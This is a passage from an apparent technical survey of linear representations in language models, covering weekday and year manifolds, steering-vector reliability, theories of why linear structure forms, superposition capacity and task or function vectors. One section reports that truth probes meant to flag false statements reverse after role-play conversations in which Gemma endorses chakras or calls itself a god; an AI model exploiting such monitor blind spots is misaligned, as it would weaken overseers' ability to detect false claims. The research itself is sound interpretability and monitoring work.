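Drawing a circle through the points for the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" was slightly nearer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" was. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

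They reproduced the shifts, but the largest was about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway along the circle to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

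When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one day's angle rather than falling between the two. They moved towards the centre as the days became more equally likely.

When the researchers steered around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes when steering at layer 28, which is close to the output, so few later layers could amplify or suppress the differences. Some of this unevenness at layer 2 arises because the model has a separate token for each day. Weekdays are also naturally discrete, so these results don't rule out continuous curves for other concepts.

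### Colours, dates and years

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examined concepts that vary more smoothly. In an OpenAI model that gives each text a single vector, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year formed another loop. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

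According to Modell and colleagues, the representation of years bends because a curve through more dimensions lets later layers read more functions of the year with a linear operation. Suppose z runs from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 1999. If the activation contains only z, any linear reading of it rises or falls steadily, so none can be highest in the middle of the century. If the activation also contains z² along a separate direction, a linear operation can read z − z², which peaks at z = 0.5.

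Modell and colleagues also asked whether distance along the curve matches distance in time. They prove that if cosine similarity between nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, distance along the curve is proportional to the distance between those values. Calendar distance fit poorly, because recent years were further apart along the curve. Spacing the years by log(2019 − year) fit much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between distances on this scale and distances along the curve. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. The researchers chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year, but they tried the logarithm only after the calendar scale had failed, so the fit needs confirmation on another model.

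They also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B bend noticeably in a third dimension, which flat plots hide.

### Which version of the hypothesis fails

All these shapes can lie in small linear subspaces, so they refute only a strong version of the hypothesis that requires single directions. Engels and colleagues agree, and describe their circles as linear but not one-dimensional. Modell and colleagues write the broader version as

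h(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

where the sum runs over the features present in input x. The number ρ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is present, and v_f(x) is a unit vector within that feature's own subspace. In the standard version, v_f is the same for every input. In the broader one, it can turn as the feature's value changes, for example from Monday to Tuesday.

Linear probes still work when a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. A probe whose direction points from the centre to Wednesday gives Wednesday a higher score than any other day. But a single steering vector does not have the same effect at every point on the circle.

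The broader version also makes a weaker claim. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional subspace, so finding a subspace for the weekdays means little unless it has fewer than six dimensions. Lee and colleagues also list one counterexample that a larger subspace does not easily explain. Csordás and colleagues found that some recurrent networks represent a token's position in concentric layers, so the size of a vector encodes the position instead of its direction. That result concerns an older type of network, not transformers.

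### A truth direction that reverses

A direction can also work well on isolated questions and then fail partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". They ran each question with both answers and saved the activation at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

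They summarized how well this direction separates the answers with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers to question qᵢ. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the same question subtracts 2. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

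The first test used a short prompt in which the user declares it "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example questions with false answers. A direction trained without this prompt separated true from false answers cleanly at the start, much less well after the first exchange, and in reverse after the examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

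The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, since this is normally also the true one. To separate the two, the researchers retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. The labels were always factually correct, so the new direction had to identify true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The retrained direction still worked on general facts after both conversations, but its margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

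| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers counted the model as correct when it denied having subjective experience. The chakras questions have less disputed answers, so the reversal on them is better evidence.

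Several variations help narrow down the cause:

- A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one.
- In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- When the user asked for a review of the chakras conversation and the model criticized its own replies, the margin partly recovered.
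- Science fiction had much less effect. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin barely changed. A story about a language model gaining consciousness shifted it more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model is worse at using long contexts. The study's main weakness is that it covers few conversations.

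### Did the probe ever measure truth?

The probe's weights stayed fixed during each conversation, so the activations must have changed. One explanation is that the model's representation of truth changed. Another is that the probe had always measured something else that usually accompanies truth, such as what the character the model is playing would endorse.

Training on opposite day would not rule out the second possibility, that the probe tracks the character's beliefs. Someone playing the game says false things without believing them, so such a probe could still label every training example correctly. It would then fail in the chakras conversation, where the character appears to believe the false claims.

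The role-play explanation fits the variations well. The margin followed whichever side Gemma was arguing, and it changed little when Gemma had only told a story. General facts were mostly unaffected, as we would expect if Gemma was playing a character who believes in chakras but still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a lasting change in what the model "believes".

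The model's answers and activations reversed together, and the reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked. Both results fit a deeper change, but we would also expect them if the model were role-playing.

A probe trained on many characters would be a better test. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on facts and deliberately wrong answers, and it still worked during role-play. This suggests that information about truth can remain in another direction, although their characters came from instructions rather than long conversations. If such a probe also worked after the chakras conversation, that would show that the original probe had measured the wrong thing. If every probe failed, it would be more likely that the representation itself had changed.

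Whatever the cause, someone using the probe to catch false statements may miss them, because the probe starts to rate false claims as true in the same conversations in which the model starts to make them.

### Steering that helps one input and hurts another

Steering can reverse in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues extracted a direction from the token before the answer and used it to push Gemma towards "yes". On questions about chakras, the direction pushed Gemma towards "yes" without any earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On questions about consciousness, it had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

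Steering is also uneven when the context stays the same. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the target answer's logit minus the alternative's. They defined steerability as the slope of a line fitted to this difference as a function of steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

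On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, which an average can hide. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, and the vector appears to work.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data by randomizing which letter marked the target answer, but steering still worked better on some datasets when the target was A, and on others when it was B. On many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually also worked when the instructions changed, but less well on average.

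Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat that a steering vector would be unreliable, using 36 datasets. Steering worked better on datasets where the difference within each training pair pointed more closely in the direction of the average difference, and where the steering direction better separated positive from negative examples. If the individual differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of them.

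Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line approximates a behaviour poorly. The weekday example shows how this could happen, since adding the step from Monday to Tuesday moves Saturday back towards Friday. But the two measures don't show that any behaviour lies on a curve, because a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own straight direction, would also produce activation differences that point in different directions.

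### The cylindrical hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that steering would be uneven even if every concept had a fixed direction. They reason that these directions can't all be perpendicular, because a model has more concepts than dimensions.

Take one input, and let r be its current activation and r_c the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The ideal steering vector for this input is their difference, which Gao and colleagues assume is a weighted sum of concept directions:

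v_d = r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ

Suppose v_d = (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept. The sideways parts, (0, 1) and (0, −1), cancel. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will rarely equal (2, 0) exactly. A small error in the direction (0, 1) adds more of the target concept, while one in the direction (0, −1) adds more of the other concept, and the target may then appear late or not at all.

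With more dimensions, the vector's error can point at any angle around v_d. The name comes from picturing v_d as the axis of a cylinder. The angle around that axis determines whether the error helps or hurts, and Gao and colleagues call the helpful range of angles a sensitive sector.

The sector is hard to predict because different combinations of concepts can produce the same v_d. If a third concept lies along (1, 0), then (2, 0) could also be two units of that concept and none of the other two. Measuring v_d shows how far a steering vector deviates from the ideal, but not whether the deviation will help.

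Gao and colleagues tested the theory on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of each steering vector that was perpendicular to an input's own v_d. The target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This supports the idea that the perpendicular part affects the output.

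Another experiment compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If v_d determined the sector, inputs with similar v_d should respond at similar steering strengths. The correlation between similarity in v_d and similarity in steering strength was only −0.034. The theory predicts this weak correlation, but a noisy measure of when the concept first appears would also produce it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that v_d doesn't predict an input's response than it is evidence for cylinders.

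Agreement among training examples, which Braun measures, can help predict whether a steering vector will work on most of a dataset, but under this theory its effect on a single input may still be unpredictable. Anyone who relies on a steering vector should therefore report how often it backfires as well as its average effect.

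## Why training might produce linear structure

Developers train a model to predict the next token, not to represent concepts as directions. Researchers have therefore tried to explain these directions by studying the training objective, the architecture and the statistics of text. A good explanation also has to account for concepts that a model doesn't represent as directions.

### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

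Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from three premises:

1. Text reflects hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of them and leaves others open, and the values of all the concepts together determine the next word. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not sex, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".
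2. The model applies softmax to the dot products h·u(y) of the final activation h and each word's unembedding vector u(y).
3. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's numbers in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

Two arguments lead to the conclusion that word pairs differing in a single concept end up with parallel vector differences, so u(queen) − u(king) points the same way as u(woman) − u(man).

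One route depends on the data. Suppose sex is independent of every other concept. Then in any context that leaves sex open, the odds of the female word over the male word are the same for every pair:

h·[u(queen) − u(king)] = h·[u(woman) − u(man)] = log [P(female) / P(male)]

If two vectors have the same dot product with each of these activations, their difference is orthogonal to all of them. But concepts in real text are rarely independent. For example, nurses and monarchs have different ratios of women to men.

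The other route doesn't need independence. It uses contexts that settle the concept, such as "She is the", after which the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Softmax can't produce exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by making the difference between the two words' vectors larger. Write Δ for that difference, h₁ for the activation in a context that requires the female word, and h₀ for one that requires the male word. The relevant part of the error is

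exp(−Δ·h₁) + exp(Δ·h₀)

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of h₁ to Δ and subtracts a positive multiple of h₀. These vectors come from the contexts, so they are the same for every word pair. As training continues, the differences for all pairs therefore grow towards one shared direction, and their initial directions matter less.

For example, let h₁ = (1, 0) and h₀ = (−1, 0), and let two word pairs start with differences of (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The cosine between the differences is −0.6. Training changes only the first coordinate of each difference. When that coordinate reaches 5 in both, the cosine is 0.92, and when it reaches 10, the cosine is 0.98. But the updates shrink as the error falls, so reaching 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5, and the cosine reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite training.

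Jiang and colleagues prove that if training also adjusts the activations, h₁ − h₀ lines up with Δ as well, given suitable starting values. The direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it would then coincide under the ordinary dot product, with no need for the causal inner product. Gradient descent can favour a particular set of angles even though the softmax formula alone doesn't.

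In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The simulations gave each context and each word its own adjustable vector instead of using a transformer, so the result supports the claim that the objective and gradient descent are enough to produce linear structure.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. The researchers ran the same sentences in two languages through LLaMA-2-7B and compared the average difference in activations with the word-pair directions for 27 concepts. Matching concepts lined up better than unrelated ones, but their cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

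The proofs also assume that each word corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax this assumption and find that the final activation is approximately

h(x) ≈ A·log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the text x, and A and b are fixed. If two changes of context alter these log-probabilities by the same amounts, they shift the activation by the same vector. The approximation still requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely.

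### Why alignment stays imperfect

Measured directions are rarely as parallel as these theorems suggest. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training process exactly for a simple linear network that learns about two concepts, shape and colour. They measured the cosine α between two versions of the shape direction, red square minus red circle and blue square minus blue circle. After long training it reaches

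α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is the ratio of how much the inputs vary with the particular combination of shape and colour to how much they vary with shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network has to produce. Alignment is perfect if either ratio is zero, but the alignment α is only 0.6 if both are 0.25. If a network starts with very small weights, its alignment can stay close to perfect for a long time before falling to this value, so the result may depend on when training stops.

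Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common types of non-linear function can't strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, they removed the non-linear function from the feedforward part just before the final activation. Word-pair differences became more parallel for all 18 language pairs they tried. Linear probes also generalized better, but only by about one percentage point on average.

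### Linear connections between parts of the model

Linear structure may also come from the model's architecture. Attention heads copy information between tokens using linear weights, and the unembedding is also linear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if a later part of the model reads a feature through such a linear connection, the information it reads must lie in the same linear subspace in every context. Unlike the softmax argument, this one applies at every layer.

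To test it, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. From some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A model with a non-linear output step can therefore learn linear structure, but it doesn't have to.

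But the argument assumes much of what it is meant to explain. With an ordinary linear output, a model that is 95% accurate already contains a linear readout that is 95% accurate. The theorem explains why features that are read linearly have a stable location, but it doesn't predict which features a model will read linearly or explain why truth or sentiment should be among them. Feedforward layers can also combine several linear readings into a non-linear one.

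### Facts that often occur together

None of these arguments explains why the same model represents some relations linearly and not others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) proposed that a linear map from one half of a fact to the other should form if the two halves appear together often enough in the training data.

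They studied relations such as a country's largest city and a company's chief executive in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, three models with public training data. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject to answer, the kind Sakata and colleagues later used for hierarchies. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked.

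In the OLMo models, the success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Relations were consistently linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 in GPT-J's and 4,000 in OLMo-1B's. The relation between country and capital is well above these thresholds, while the one between company and chief executive is below them.

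The OLMo thresholds held at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations with enough examples were linear early in training, which suggests that the number of examples matters more than the amount of training. The smaller OLMo model needed more examples, but three models are too few to establish that model size matters.

Merullo and colleagues also used this link in reverse, estimating how often a word appeared in the training data from how linear its relation was. They trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of words, compared with 42% when it used only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence. Some estimates were still far off. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

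All of this evidence is correlational. Models also recall common facts more accurately, so linearity could result from learning a fact well rather than directly from frequency. The relation between stars and constellations suggests that accurate recall doesn't always come with strong linearity. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly after five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked, and each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. A better test would train models on text in which researchers had varied how often particular pairs occur.

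### A direction for truth

Truth needs a different explanation, because no pair of next words differs only in truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests one based on which statements tend to appear together. If true statements usually occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, knowing whether a text has been truthful so far helps predict what comes next, so training should favour a model that keeps track of it.

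The first premise has only modest support. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and pairs of false events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the article. If an article accurately reported that a strike didn't take place, the strike would be labelled false, so the figures don't show that inaccurate statements cluster together.

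The second step is easier to test in a small model. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. In most sequences both facts were correct, and in the rest both answers were random. The model can recognize a false sequence as follows:

1. From the first subject, it recalls the correct answer.
2. Attention combines this recalled answer with the answer that actually appears. If they match, much of the two signals cancels, which leaves a shorter vector.
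3. The normalization step divides the vector by its length, so everything else in a shorter vector becomes larger.
4. The logit for the memorized second answer therefore becomes larger after a true first fact, and the model gives that answer more confidently.

The third step, normalization, creates a truth direction. Suppose that every activation contains the same part (1, 0), and that a mismatch adds (0, 2) or (0, −2), depending on the words. Before normalization, the first coordinate is 1 for both true and false facts, and the second averages zero for both, so no linear probe can separate them. After normalization, true facts are at (1, 0) and false ones are at (0.45, ±0.89), so the first coordinate separates them.

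When 99% of training sequences were true, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. The delay makes sense because the model can detect a mismatch only after it has memorized the facts. In small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary sentences that were either both true or both false, memorization also came before the truth direction.

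When two false sentences preceded a question, Llama-3-8B assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability than when two true sentences did. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model that copies the pattern of its examples would also give worse answers after false ones. The researchers present their mechanism as one possible origin of a truth direction and think large models are unlikely to use exactly that mechanism.

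### How many features fit

All these explanations are compatible, in principle, with a model needing far more concepts than it has dimensions. The model can represent features in superposition, where the interference between them stays small if few of them are active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how far this can go. They separate two requirements that researchers often treat as one:

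- **Linear storage:** the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ, so h = Σ zᵢaᵢ.
- **Linear reading:** each feature has a probe bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within ε of zᵢ.

Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once, with each feature's strength between −1 and 1. If a model may use any method to read the features, classical results on compressed sensing show that k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. The method used there finds the strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the activation, which is not a linear operation. If reading must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, k² log m dimensions are enough and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, both up to constant factors.

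Their proof of the upper bound uses random directions and gives a usable formula, d = 4k² ln(m)/ε². With ε = 0.5, which is accurate enough to tell whether a feature is present (1) or absent (0), these numbers of dimensions are sufficient:

| Features stored | At most 4 active | At most 8 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,540 | 14,150 |
| 1 billion | 5,310 | 21,220 |

The 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7b could therefore hold a million features if no more than four were active at once. Storing a thousand times as many features would take only 50% more dimensions, but doubling the number active at once would take four times as many dimensions. If the features were read non-linearly, the same doubling would take only about 1.9 times as many dimensions for a million features. Adding a threshold or a standard activation function to each probe doesn't remove this disadvantage of linear reading.

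These figures guarantee success even in the worst case, when all the interference adds up. For the 131,000 features in Jørgensen and Hansen's sparse autoencoders, with ten active at a time, the formula would require about 18,900 dimensions. But with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference from ten active features typically has a standard deviation of about 0.05, a tenth of the permitted error. A model that only has to be right on most inputs can therefore store far more features than the guarantee suggests.

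The feature directions can be far from perpendicular to each other, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The proofs even include cases where all the feature directions are similar. Capacity is therefore no obstacle to linear representation, but these results don't show that training will produce such an arrangement.

### Last-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

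The softmax arguments apply only to the last layer, but most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and note that most of the non-linear representations in their survey came from the last layer.

Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why linear structure would be strongest in the middle layers, because alignment in their deep linear networks changes steadily from the first layer to the last and so can't peak in between. Saurez and colleagues' argument allows for linear structure at every layer, but it doesn't explain why the middle layers would have more.

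*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers in three models with different architectures on a benchmark of tasks that use a model's activations to represent text. On nearly every task, at least one middle layer did better than the last layer, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points. The proposed reason is that middle layers discard low-level noise but keep most of the useful information. This could explain why they contain more information about a concept, but not why that information is represented linearly.

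*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) suggests that the middle and final layers do different jobs. In 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, attention at every layer wrote its updates at 75 to 96 degrees from the direction of the final prediction. The model's eventual answer became its top prediction only at about layer 9 on average. Oskin argues that attention averages information across tokens, which would blur the predictions if it happened in the directions the unembedding reads.

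Angles near 90 degrees are common in high dimensions, so an intervention provides better evidence than measuring angles. When the vectors that attention averages were rotated 10 degrees towards the output directions, prediction error increased 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of an average, the two rotations increased the error by almost the same amount. Middle layers may therefore have room for concepts that don't bear directly on the next word. But the models were small, and the experiment didn't test whether concepts are more linear in the middle layers.

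Part of the mismatch may also come from comparing different concepts. The theory covers properties of the next word, such as whether it is "king" or "queen", while many experiments test for truth, sentiment or political slant, which affect a whole passage. At most tokens, representing these broader properties in the final activation would do little to help predict the next word. One could test this explanation by probing for sentiment after "The film was", where the next word depends on it, and after "The film was directed", where it doesn't. If the explanation is right, probes on the last layer should work nearly as well as probes on the middle layers in the first case but not in the second.

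## How a task is represented as a vector

To complete "hot → cold, up → down, day →", a model has to work out a rule from the examples and then apply it to "day". In 2023, two research groups showed that these steps can happen in separate runs. They saved activations while a model read a prompt with examples, then inserted them while it read a prompt without any, and the model often still performed the task.

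### Overwriting one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, describe in-context learning as two stages. The first layers turn the examples S into a vector θ, and the remaining layers apply θ to the query x:

θ = A(S), output = f(x; θ)

This split requires that θ doesn't depend on the query and that f doesn't use the examples directly. An ordinary run guarantees neither, because the last token can attend to both. Their procedure separates them:

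1. Write a prompt with examples that ends in a dummy query and an arrow, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's activation with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the task vector, since the second prompt has no examples, and the query must have come from the second prompt, since corn doesn't appear in the first. The layers after L must therefore combine the rule with the query.

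Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, plurals, antonyms and capital cities. They used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families, and chose the layer L on separate data. The best layer was always an intermediate one. With a task vector in place of examples, the models kept on average about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%.

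An ordinary prompt still contains the examples, so later layers could use them directly and make little use of the task vector. To test this, the researchers gave a model examples of one task and overwrote the last activation with the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

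### Adding the outputs of a few attention heads

Overwriting an activation transfers everything in it, including any traces of the dummy query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked instead for the attention heads that carry the task:

1. For each head j, average its output at the last token over many prompts for task t. Call this average āⱼ(t).
2. Shuffle the answers among a prompt's examples, so that they no longer show a rule, and record the probability of the correct final answer.
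3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The change in probability is that head's causal indirect effect.
4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task.

The result is the function vector:

v(t) = Σ āⱼ(t), summed over the selected heads

Suppose that on a shuffled prompt, the model gives "dirty", the opposite of "clean", a probability of 0.10, and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.18. That head's effect on this prompt is 0.08. Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

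Todd and colleagues added function vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through three models and averaged the accuracy over six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

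The tests included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten ordinary examples, so each figure is a percentage of those queries. On 34 more tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors gave 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Improving accuracy with shuffled examples is easier because those prompts still show what kind of word the answer should be.

The function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When given 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Todd and colleagues also tested whether adding function vectors together combines their tasks.

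These results can't be ranked against Hendel and colleagues' because the models, tasks and ways of measuring accuracy differ. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, ran both methods on the same tasks in newer models. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Task | Eight examples | No examples | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
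| Uppercase | 100% | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| Translation | 68.8% | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| Removing duplicates | 76.6% | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% |
| Reversing a list | 67.2% | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics | 90.8% | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% |

Neither method is consistently better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the function vector did better on translation but much worse on uppercase. Both methods recover much of the ordinary accuracy when the task is to look up or change a single word, but little of it on list reversal.

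Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a vector can produce the right top answer while changing the other probabilities a great deal. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compare whole predictions:

d = average over queries of KL(P_examples ‖ P_vector)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In tests of four extraction methods on text classification, a smaller d correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. Researchers can compute d on unlabelled queries because it doesn't require the correct answers.

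### Which heads carry the task

A function vector depends on how the researcher selects the heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) selected heads without shuffled prompts. They estimated what each head would typically write at a colon in ordinary text, subtracted this from the head's average output at the last colon of each prompt for a task, and chose the ten heads with the largest differences.

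In Gemma-2-2B, this selection shared only two or three heads with the causal selection on each of six tasks, and its heads came from earlier layers. When the researchers summed the heads' raw outputs, the new selection scored 96% on past tense and 79% on antonyms, compared with 47% and 57% for the causal selection. On capital cities, the new selection scored 1% and the causal selection 91%. In GPT-J, the two selections overlapped more and were equally accurate. At least in Gemma-2-2B, a task can have more than one working function vector, built from largely different heads.

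In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some of the selected heads in three Pythia models support the correct answer ("writers") and others suppress it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. A canceller in one task can be a writer in another, so a head's average effect over many tasks can be close to zero even if its effect on each one is large.

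A vector may contain only part of a task. Adler and colleagues built a vector for capital cities in GPT-2 small from how its attention heads' outputs differed from their typical outputs. With this vector, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector specified the kind of answer but didn't make the model look up the country's capital.

### How the examples add up

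The original methods average over prompts or treat the examples as a block, so they don't show what each example contributes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

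Part of the answer follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so we can group the tokens by example:

u = A₁u₁ + A₂u₂ + … + Aₙuₙ + A_q u_q

Here Aᵢ is the total attention on example i, uᵢ is the attention-weighted average of what the head reads there, and A_q and u_q are the corresponding quantities for the query. This sum is exact, but its weights can differ across heads and prompts. It is less obvious that one weight per example could describe all the selected heads together, or that the same weights would work for other prompts.

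Wang and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Mask the attention so that the last token can attend only to example i and the query.
2. Add up the outputs of the function-vector heads to get a vector vᵢ for that example, and repeat for the other examples.
3. Run the full prompt without the mask to get its function vector v.
4. Fit v ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ by least squares, with one weight per position for a whole batch of prompts.

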